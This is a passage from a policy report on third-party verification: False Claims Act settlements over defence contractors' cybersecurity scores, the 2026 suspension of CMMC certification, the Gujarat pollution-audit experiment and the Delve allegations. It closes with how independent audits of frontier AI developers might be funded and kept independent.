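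The cases against the two large companies include less detail about scores. The conduct alleged against Raytheon ran from 2015 to 2021, so most of it came before contractors had to file scores. The government alleged that the company had no security plan for an internal development system on which it did unclassified defence work, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Nightwing was part of the settlement because it had taken over the business in 2024, though the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud* states that it had no part in the alleged violations. A buyer can therefore inherit liability for false assurances given before it took over a business.

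Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems for missiles and spacecraft, came closest to a verdict. It settled with its former employee Brian Markus on the second day of trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. Markus, who had litigated the case, received $2.61 million, or 29% of the $9 million settlement. The whistleblowers' shares in the other three cases were between 18% and 23%.

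### Who finds out, and how long it takes

Insiders brought five of the six cases. In at least four of those, they had worked in security, information technology or engineering, so they were well placed to compare what their employer reported with what it had installed. The insiders also stood to gain money, which is a reason to treat their complaints with some caution until investigators have tested them.

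Relying on insiders to report false claims probably leaves large gaps. A university or a big defence company employs many people who understand its security, but a 60-person machining company may have only a part-time technician and a consultant who visits twice a year. If both of them believe the company's security score, no insider will report it as false. The LOGZONE case suggests that government inspections can reach some firms where no insider comes forward.

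The MORSECORP case shows that an outside assessment does not by itself expose a false claim. The consultant gave the company a damning score, but the Pentagon's database still listed 104. The company corrected the entry only after a lawsuit by its head of security and a subpoena.

None of these cases required the government to prove that an attacker had stolen anything, because the legal wrong is taking money while misrepresenting security. Based on the public allegations, only the Aerojet suit involved hacking. Aerojet had reported the hacking attempts to the government but allegedly did not mention that the targeted systems fell below the required standard, according to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022).

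A breach could still affect the size of a settlement. Penn State's settlement, unlike nearly all the earlier ones in the initiative, included no figure for restitution. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin'* (2024) raises the possibility that the government had trouble showing a loss without a breach. Later settlements make this explanation look weaker, because MORSECORP, Raytheon, Georgia Tech and LOGZONE each paid half of their settlement as restitution, and the government alleged no breach in any of those cases.

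False Claims Act cases are slow to expose false security claims. Aerojet settled about seven years after the suit began, going by its 2015 case number, or about five if FCW's 2017 date is right. Raytheon's former director of engineering sued in August 2021, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend*, and the company settled nearly four years later. Georgia Tech settled in September 2025, more than three years after its former employees sued and nearly five after it filed the disputed score. LOGZONE settled four years and eight months after its perfect score.

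Part of the delay comes from the seal on the complaint, which lets the government investigate without alerting the firm but also keeps the allegation from competitors and the public. In the Georgia Tech case, the whistleblowers sued in July 2022 and the government did not join until February 2024. The Pentagon learns of the complaint at once and can send its own inspectors, so the delay matters more to anyone else who relies on the firm's security.

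### Why the cases can't give a rate of false reporting

A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Georgia Tech's contracting arm records that the contractor "strictly denies" the allegations, and both sides cited the cost and uncertainty of litigation as reasons to settle. An innocent defendant may settle to avoid the risk of triple damages, and the government may accept a smaller sum because its case is doubtful. Georgia Tech paid far less than observers had expected, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). The low sum could mean that the evidence was weak or that the government's loss was small. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Penn State is likewise neither an admission by the university nor a concession by the government.

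The six cases therefore deserve different weights. MORSECORP admitted that its score of 104 stayed in the database long after a consultant had contradicted it. LOGZONE's scores of 110 and −170 are both on record, but the company did not admit knowing that it fell short. For the other four, the public record contains detailed allegations that insiders and the government thought worth pursuing, but no finding on whether they were true.

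Even if every allegation were true, the cases would not show how common false reporting is, because they are not a random sample of contractors. A case becomes public only if someone notices the falsehood, is willing to report it, can show that the firm knew, and persuades the government or a lawyer that the money at stake is worth the effort. Suppose the authorities had caught six of the roughly 80,000 contractors with this kind of information filing false scores. If they catch one false reporter in ten, about 60 contractors filed false scores, or less than 0.1%. If they catch one in a thousand, about 6,000 did, or 7.5%.

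Inspections are a better source of evidence, since inspectors also visit firms that nobody has accused. DIBCAC has inspected hundreds of firms, but only one of the six settlements began with one of its assessments. Perhaps gross misreporting was rare among those firms, or perhaps officials usually let a firm fix its gaps and seldom ask whether its earlier score was honest.

The cases also overrepresent large errors. Government lawyers have good reason to pursue a gap of 246 or 280 points, but little reason to pursue a firm that claimed 106 when a strict assessor would have given it 95, because the firm could defend most of the disputed points under the scoring rules. Small exaggerations could therefore be common and still rarely appear in these cases.

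## What happened when the Pentagon moved to certified outside assessors?

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 and spent six years preparing it. It suspended outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a general requirement. By August, private assessors had certified about 2,000 of the 80,000 contractors that hold sensitive government information, or roughly 2.5%. For the rest, the Pentagon still relies mainly on self-assessment.

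### Six years of preparation

In December 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to build a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity within about six weeks, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025). The Pentagon released the first version of CMMC in early 2020 and set out the framework that September, in the same interim rule that made contractors file SPRS scores. Contractors objected that the framework was too complex and that outside assessments would cost too much. Many of the objectors were small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, as GAO noted in its 2026 report.

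In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, CMMC 2.0. It had fewer levels, let more contractors assess themselves and reserved outside assessors for more sensitive information, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the think tank CSIS. Officials then had to write the regulations, and HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* describes the programme as largely on hold until late 2024. The final rule of October 2024 set up the programme, and a second rule, which came into force on November 10, 2025, put it into contracts.

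Phase I began that day and allowed contracts to require a CMMC self-assessment. Phase II would have brought in private assessors a year later, and Phase III government assessors a year after that. Phase IV would have extended CMMC to every covered contract from November 2028.

### Who checks whom

CMMC mostly checks requirements that contractors already had. It sorts contracts into three levels by the sensitivity of the information involved.

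| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks under the 2024 rule | Who checks since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 of NIST SP 800-171 | A C3PAO every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor | The contractor |
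| 3 | The same kind of information, for critical programmes | The 110, plus 24 more | DIBCAC every three years, once the contractor has passed Level 2 | Not in use |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The 60-person company that machines aircraft parts from Pentagon drawings would probably have needed a C3PAO assessment, because such drawings count as defence-related information. The assessors would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. They would have a fair chance of learning about the USB stick when they interviewed the machinist, even though a manager doing a self-assessment could leave the workshop network out of scope without asking anyone.

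A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises C3PAOs under a contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon doesn't pay it for this work, and it charges candidates fees. A candidate must complete 12 steps, and the Cyber AB checks ten of them, including a background check, a review for foreign ownership, proof of insurance, a process for appeals and evidence of qualified staff. The Pentagon handles the other two. Its CMMC office runs a separate background check, and DIBCAC assesses the candidate's own network against the same 110 requirements that the candidate will later apply to contractors, all of which the candidate must meet to pass.

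The Cyber AB must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for bodies that accredit assessors, within two years of the programme's start. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB also trained and certified the individual assessors, but in December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that it was handing that job to ISACA, a professional association.

A code of conduct requires C3PAOs to avoid conflicts of interest, including apparent ones, and a firm that breaks it can lose its authorisation. The boundary between consulting and assessing is less clear for individuals. GAO describes a grade called Certified Professional, whose holders advise contractors on their security but can also join assessment teams under a more senior assessor, who makes the final decisions. Doing both for the same client would plainly be a conflict.

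A C3PAO must upload its data and results to a Pentagon computer system, according to The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). This addresses part of the problem in the MORSECORP case, where the Pentagon's database kept showing a good score after a consultant had given the company a very poor one. But a contractor can still pay for a private practice assessment before the official one, as The Cyber AB did.

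### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's auditors reviewed the application files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. They also sat in on three of DIBCAC's assessments of candidates, choosing neither sample at random.

Ten of the 12 steps were in order at all 11 firms. The problems were with the signed agreements and the checks on staff. For two firms, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it moved to a new computer system in 2022. The auditors pointed out that, without signed copies, the Cyber AB could not withdraw a firm's authorisation for breaking the code, so it could not enforce the conflict-of-interest rule against those two firms.

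The Cyber AB had not checked whether the quality control leads at four firms held the required certificates. Its chief executive said it hadn't strictly enforced this requirement because it didn't think the job needed technical skills. Pentagon officials said they had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but they had never put it in writing.

The auditors also faulted how the Cyber AB checked that all 11 firms had a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. If a firm said these people were on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted any that followed the firm's usual pattern. An address can still exist after someone leaves, and it doesn't show what the person does, so the Cyber AB was largely relying on the firms' own claims about who worked there.

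The auditors also thought DIBCAC should have failed two of the three candidates they watched, both over a requirement to disable accounts after a set period without use. One candidate had never set a period, but DIBCAC passed it because it had only two employees and was unlikely to have unused accounts. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared ones. DIBCAC's team chief considered shared accounts prohibited anyway, though neither the standard nor the Pentagon's guidance prohibits them. Both sides had a defensible reading, as did the strict and lenient assessors of the machining company. Outside assessors still have to interpret the requirements, though they have less reason than the contractor to interpret them generously.

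The Inspector General made ten recommendations. The most important was for the Pentagon's chief information officer to set up a process to confirm that each C3PAO had met every requirement. Officials had planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 instead. When the audit came out in January 2025, the Pentagon had carried out one recommendation and had plans for four others that satisfied the auditors. The remaining five were still in dispute, including the one on quality assurance.

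Most of these failings concern records, and some may no longer matter. The 2024 rule, for example, replaced the certified quality control lead with a looser requirement for a quality assurance function. The audit also can't show whether C3PAOs judge contractors correctly, because they were only starting to certify them when the audit was published.

### GAO's warning about assessor numbers

GAO examined the programme from December 2024 to March 2026. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead a team. Another 14 organisations had passed DIBCAC's assessment but lacked authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them.

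GAO judged the Pentagon's plans against seven elements of a good strategy and found six in place. The seventh, planning for events outside the Pentagon's control, was weak. Private firms might not train enough assessors, and small contractors might leave the defence market because of the cost. NIST had also published a third revision of the standard, SP 800-171, in May 2024, but CMMC still used the second. The Cyber AB expected that updating its training and exams could take up to a year.

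Pentagon officials told GAO they had not assessed these risks because they could not control them, and had not known they needed to document them. They said they could waive the assessment requirement if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying contractors' security. Its only recommendation was that the Pentagon assess these risks and plan for them, and the Pentagon accepted it.

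The Pentagon's own staff weren't ready either. The CMMC office thought that about 113,000 purchasing staff should take an introductory course within a year of the programme's start. By September 2025, two months before Phase I, 267 had completed it.

### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II and all later milestones. The official announcement, Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), argues that CMMC had created prohibitive costs and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. It cites reports by the federal Small Business Administration but gives no figure for how many companies had left. In another release, Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies,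 added that there were too few assessors to do all the necessary evaluations by November.

Some Pentagon offices had already begun asking for outside assessments ahead of Phase II. Besides postponing the deadline, the order required contracting officers to remove C3PAO and DIBCAC requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

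Phase I self-assessments and clause -7012 stayed in force. The Pentagon also said it would do some assessments itself. Contractors can still face False Claims Act suits over what they report, and Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may increase that risk.

McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) raised a legal objection in *Rulemaking by Memo*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare. They accept that the Pentagon may slow a schedule it set for itself. But the two CMMC rules are still law, and McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the Pentagon can't order officials to remove requirements made under those rules without first consulting the public. They also object that the Pentagon barred all waivers during the review, although the 2024 rule lets senior officials grant them case by case.

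### Were the reasons sound?

Most of the cost comes from meeting the security standard, which contractors must do in any case, so the cost argument is weaker than it seems. The Small Business Administration put the total at about $594,000 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $389,000 for one that assesses itself, so the suspension removes about a third of the cost. CSIS gives a better reason for concern about small firms. Large contractors had been demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that held no controlled information, in case they received some later, and most of the cost was new for those subcontractors.

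Davies said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments and that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents chose to answer a request about reducing the burden of compliance, so they may not be typical of contractors. Internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry, according to *CMMC Pause*, an account by the security company Hive Systems of reporting by Federal News Network. Consistent with the cost figures, some responses named the cost of assessors, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection.

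The dispute over assessor numbers is harder to settle. McLaughlin and Rishikof used figures from the Cyber AB's monthly meetings to show that new certifications rose from 123 in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026. They estimate that assessors working at half capacity could have issued about 2,939 certificates in that period, but issued only 1,666. They conclude that there was no shortage of assessors.

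Assessors probably had time to spare, but this was before most contractors needed a certificate. A certificate lasts three years, so if only half of the 80,000 contractors with controlled information needed one, assessors would have to complete about 1,100 assessments a month. McLaughlin and Rishikof put half capacity at a little over 400 a month by the end of the period, so full capacity would be a little over 800. The full programme would therefore have needed more assessors than existed in mid-2026.

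However, the full programme was not due until November 2028, and the workforce was growing fast. The Cyber AB reported more than 1,100 certified assessors by August 2026, up from 633 eight months earlier, and expected to have enough by the end of 2028. According to McLaughlin and Rishikof, the Pentagon compared roughly 100,000 companies with roughly 100 assessors. That comparison exaggerates the problem because the roughly 100 assessors are firms, not individuals, and not all the companies would have needed certificates in the first month. Whether there were enough assessors for November 2026 depends on how many contracts would have required a certificate that winter, and neither side's figures include that number.

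### Had self-assessment already failed?

In its reply to the Pentagon in August 2026, the Cyber AB called self-assessment "a failed methodology" that had not worked even under the threat of False Claims Act suits. It saw two alternatives, government inspection and private certification, and considered government inspection impossible at the necessary scale. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue similarly and complain that the Pentagon never explained why it was returning to a method it had abandoned as unreliable. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026).

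The Cyber AB has an obvious interest, because it exists to run the certification system. Its most persuasive evidence is its admission that, when it had to meet the same 110 requirements as contractors, its own self-assessment "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice assessment and DIBCAC inspection that followed. It explains that the employees who run a company's security must also report its faults, and may fear that managers will blame them for what they find. The Cyber AB knew that DIBCAC was coming and had no contract bid that depended on a high score, so a contractor without those advantages would probably assess itself even less rigorously.

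DIBCAC found that three-quarters of the firms it inspected did not meet the standard, and CSIS cites a 2022 Inspector General review that found problems at all ten research contractors it examined. These results show that years of self-assessment had not brought contractors into compliance, but they do not show how many had filed false scores.

There is also little evidence yet on how well certification works. The Cyber AB points to its 2,000 certificates, four times the 500 or so the Pentagon had projected for the first year. But that count does not show whether the assessors were right or whether certified firms lose less information to spies.

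### What the task force proposed

The Pentagon gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the programme, and the task force first met on July 16. In September Davies said that CMMC should rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. The Cyber AB had raised the same problem. If a certified contractor makes a significant change to its network, it must pay for a complete new assessment, even if the change improves security. The Cyber AB suggested checking only the part that had changed, and giving contractors credit for monitoring their networks continuously. It also proposed requiring at least two certified assessors per assessment instead of three, which would let the existing assessors cover more assessments.

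By late October the task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Among the short-term steps, Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Changes that would take longer include recognising work done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing some gaps and moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form.

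As of October 30 these were only options, and the Pentagon had set no new date for Phase II. The original date passed in November, and at the start of December 2026 the programme was still in Phase I, with contractors assessing themselves.

### Why it took so long

Writing the rules took the most time. Four years passed between the announcement of CMMC 2.0 and the start of Phase I. The delay also limited the supply of assessors, because firms had little reason to train people for work that no contract yet required. Those that did had to wait for DIBCAC to inspect them and for staff background investigations, which take several months. The Cyber AB warned in August that the assessment industry would not survive another long wait for new rules. If the Cyber AB is right, a suspension partly justified by a shortage of assessors could make the shortage worse.

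Pressure from industry is harder to measure. Contractors' complaints led to the 2021 redesign, and CSIS reports that Pentagon officials and small-business groups held discussions for months before the suspension. But Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) points out that the concerns about cost were years old. The Pentagon had heard them and still started Phase I in November 2025.

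A change of priorities probably explains the timing better. CMMC's founders had worried most about suppliers that could not keep secrets, but the officials who suspended it worried more about having too few suppliers. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, wanted more companies making weapons and faster delivery, and Davies's memo called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with expanding the supplier base quickly. According to McLaughlin and Rishikof, the two memos that carried out the suspension discuss burdens and red tape at length but never mention China, Russia or espionage.

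## Do outside assessors report what they find?

Outside assessors often fail to report what they find when the organisation they assess chooses and pays them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported that 7% of the factories exceeded a limit on air pollution, but independent inspectors put the figure at 59%. When the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

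Defence contractors also choose and pay their C3PAOs. Suppose the owner of the machining company asks around and hears that one firm would probably give the company 95 points and another 106. Both firms can defend their reading of the rules, but the owner has a reason to hire the second. If enough owners do the same, the stricter firm will lose business until it becomes more lenient. Shopping for assessors can therefore distort results across an industry even if no assessor lies, although auditors in Gujarat did make up data.

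### Gujarat's original audit system

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced India's first outside environmental audits because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. The more polluting plants had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

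The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, which would also void its reports on other plants.

The safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for less than half that. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees,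 so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned half of 633 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 233 plants remained in the reformed group and 240 in the other. The reform had four parts:

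- **Random assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Pay from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from the study's funds, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to take a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
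- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The parts support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win clients, even with re-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it.

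Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
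| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The old system's results are hard to explain if its auditors reported honestly. The re-checkers' readings did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if plants had been spending just enough on pollution control to comply. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have cleaned up beforehand, but so could plants in the reformed group, whose auditors still reported far more violations. The re-checked plants under the old system were not a strictly random sample, since the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the reformed group.

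Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. So the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Better incentives overcame much of the bias in Gujarat, although some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

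The higher fee alone probably would not have led auditors to report honestly. It paid them about 21,000 rupees more than the old fee, but an auditor who had been inventing samples had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take and analyse real ones. So on average, an honest audit at the new fee was slightly less profitable than a fabricated one at the old fee.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were emitting an average of 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research network that includes the study's authors, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raised the 0.21 estimate,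 and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Accurate audits changed what plants did only where bad results had serious consequences. The worst polluters did nearly all the cleaning up, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded a limit by less than half.

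Another limit was that around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the most likely to avoid filing. The study also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. The best clue is that reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a client unexpectedly re-checked under the old system then reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

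The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more reliable than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check. The blogger also considered the old system too weak to be a fair comparison. The direction of the result is unsurprising. But the old system had rotation, certification and penalties, and someone reading its rules might have expected it to work reasonably well. The experiment showed how little those rules achieved while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

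### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that looked for bias in these ratings using careful comparisons rather than experiments.

Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. One team issued the ratings, and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Some of the agency's staff could evidently see the problems, but the team closer to the clients set the original ratings.

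Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not easily explain that pattern. Both studies' findings are consistent with the Gujarat results, although credit ratings are forecasts and Gujarat's auditors were reporting measurements.

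### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for security audits. Its customers mostly want a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large businesses often ask to see one before they buy software, so suppliers have a strong reason to get one quickly. Delve promised to do in days what normally takes months, and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

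In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of faking the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Delve also allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and published a web page listing a client's security measures before the client had done any work. More than 99% of its recent clients allegedly went through two audit firms, which signed what they were given. When DeepDelver's company asked about the risk of failing, Delve replied that none of its clients had ever failed.

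The low prices in this account resemble those in Gujarat. Delve first asked for $15,000, then agreed to $6,000, including a second security certification and a 200-hour test by professional hackers. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have covered only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that the pre-filled documents are templates for customers to correct. *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a later statement by Kaushik, claims that an attacker posed as a customer, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign. One of the two audit firms has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development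 Corporate.

The allegations remain unproven, and their author is anonymous, but Delve has conceded some of the background. It says that customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls, and that many customers used auditors from its network. Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", removed some audit firms from the network and halted any automation involved in audits. This does not show that an auditor signed a report without checking, but it does show that the company preparing clients for the examination also supplied examiners. An auditor that failed too many of Delve's clients could expect Delve to send it fewer, even though Delve was not the company being audited.

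IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. Delve has offered customers free repeat audits by accredited firms. But Delve would introduce the auditors and apparently pay them, so they too would have a reason to keep it happy.

### The case for letting clients choose and pay

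The main argument for client-paid audits is that auditors have reputations to protect. An audit firm with hundreds of clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by flattering one of them. In a related study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation matters more in a market with only a few large auditors, but they note that American experience suggests this is not enough without a regulator. Reputation helps only if someone can tell good audits from bad ones and the people choosing the auditor want a good one, and plants in Gujarat could value a reputation for leniency just as much as one for accuracy.

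Clients can also hire quickly and pick an auditor who already knows their business. An accountant may need months to understand a large company's books, and much of that effort is wasted if an outside body sends someone else the next year.

Governments often can't do the work themselves either. India's state pollution boards had left 5,671 of 11,562 posts vacant, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and the national government turned to private auditors to help with the work. The Pentagon depends on C3PAOs for a similar reason. These are good reasons to use private assessors, but governments can use them without letting the client choose the assessor or negotiate the fee.

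### Remedies and their costs

Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but they pay a fixed amount and software picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the match. Random assignment costs little to run once the software exists, and it works best where auditors are interchangeable. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning assessors for more than one year in fields where they need a long time to learn about a client.

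India's national rules of 2025 are less clear. Mongabay-India reports that companies may hire auditors for their own compliance checks, and that the government has left payment to later guidelines. Vision IAS, an exam-coaching company, states in its summary *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) that the rules assign auditors at random. Both could be right if random assignment applies only to audits the government orders.

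Paying auditors from a pool removes the client's power to withhold or bargain down the fee. In the experiment, the fee for each plant was 21,000 rupees (about $420) higher than the old average, an increase of almost 90%. Most of the increase paid for work that auditors should have been doing anyway. A smaller step is to make clients pay in advance, so that they can't make payment depend on the result. New York's attorney general secured such an agreement with the credit-rating agencies in 2008, but borrowers could still choose a different agency next time.

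Re-checks require a second set of inspectors, and someone to check those inspectors if they start colluding. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole reform cost around $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, counting everyone's costs, including the equipment that plants bought to cut pollution. They call these figures far from definitive. Higher pay may be wasted without re-checks. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

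Re-checks are also harder to use for security than for pollution. Two inspectors who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. Security assessors can reasonably disagree about the same company, so someone would have to separate mistakes from differences of interpretation before docking an assessor's pay.

Mandatory rotation, which forces clients to change auditors every few years, is popular but has a poor record in Gujarat. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it for company accounts in testimony on the 2002 reforms, but Congress did not adopt it. Under rotation, each new auditor has to learn the client's business, and an auditor who must leave soon can still use a lenient report to attract the next client.

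Under a liability regime, auditors can be fined or lose their licence. Gujarat's old rules included these penalties, but they had little effect because hardly anyone checked whether the reports were true. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 went further by creating a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. This approach requires a permanent organisation with its own investigators, and it can punish only the failures it detects.

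Finally, regulators can ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. American law restricts such services, India's 2025 rules forbid them, and CMMC's code of conduct addresses the same conflict. A ban stops auditors from assessing their own advice and removes the temptation to use audits to win consulting work. But it can also shrink the supply of assessors in a young field where the same few people do both jobs, and it doesn't address the audit fee, which was enough to corrupt reporting in Gujarat.

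### Who could pay for audits of AI developers?

Philanthropists and AI developers fund most outside assessment of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues warn in an appendix that competition for developers' contracts could turn audits into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The alternatives they list are payment by insurers, a common fund run by regulators, contributions from business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy collected by an independent body. They say even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than happens now.

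Brundage and colleagues think that insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want an accurate picture of the risk. This argument is more convincing for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. An insurer's losses stop at its policy limit, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that slightly exceeds the limit from one that exceeds it a thousandfold. A regulator's fund or a levy would be closer to the pool that worked in Gujarat. But evidence on these alternatives is limited, and Brundage and colleagues recommend more research without endorsing any one of them.

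Random assignment would be hard to copy because the organisations that assess AI models are few and specialised. One concentrates on deception by models, for instance, and another on biological risks, so a lottery could easily assign the wrong one. An independent body could still choose a suitable assessor for each job. This would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable assessor, but it would depend on that body's judgement.

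Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to examine its next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that this may discourage assessors from publishing findings that could lead to them losing access. Assessors do sometimes publish criticism, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. But a developer can punish an unwelcome finding by granting less access next time, without having to explain why, and pooled funding would not change that. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. Of these, standard terms would help most with access, if they fix in advance what the assessor may see and publish, and if the developer can't refuse them.

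## How well have AI developers' own safety reports held up?

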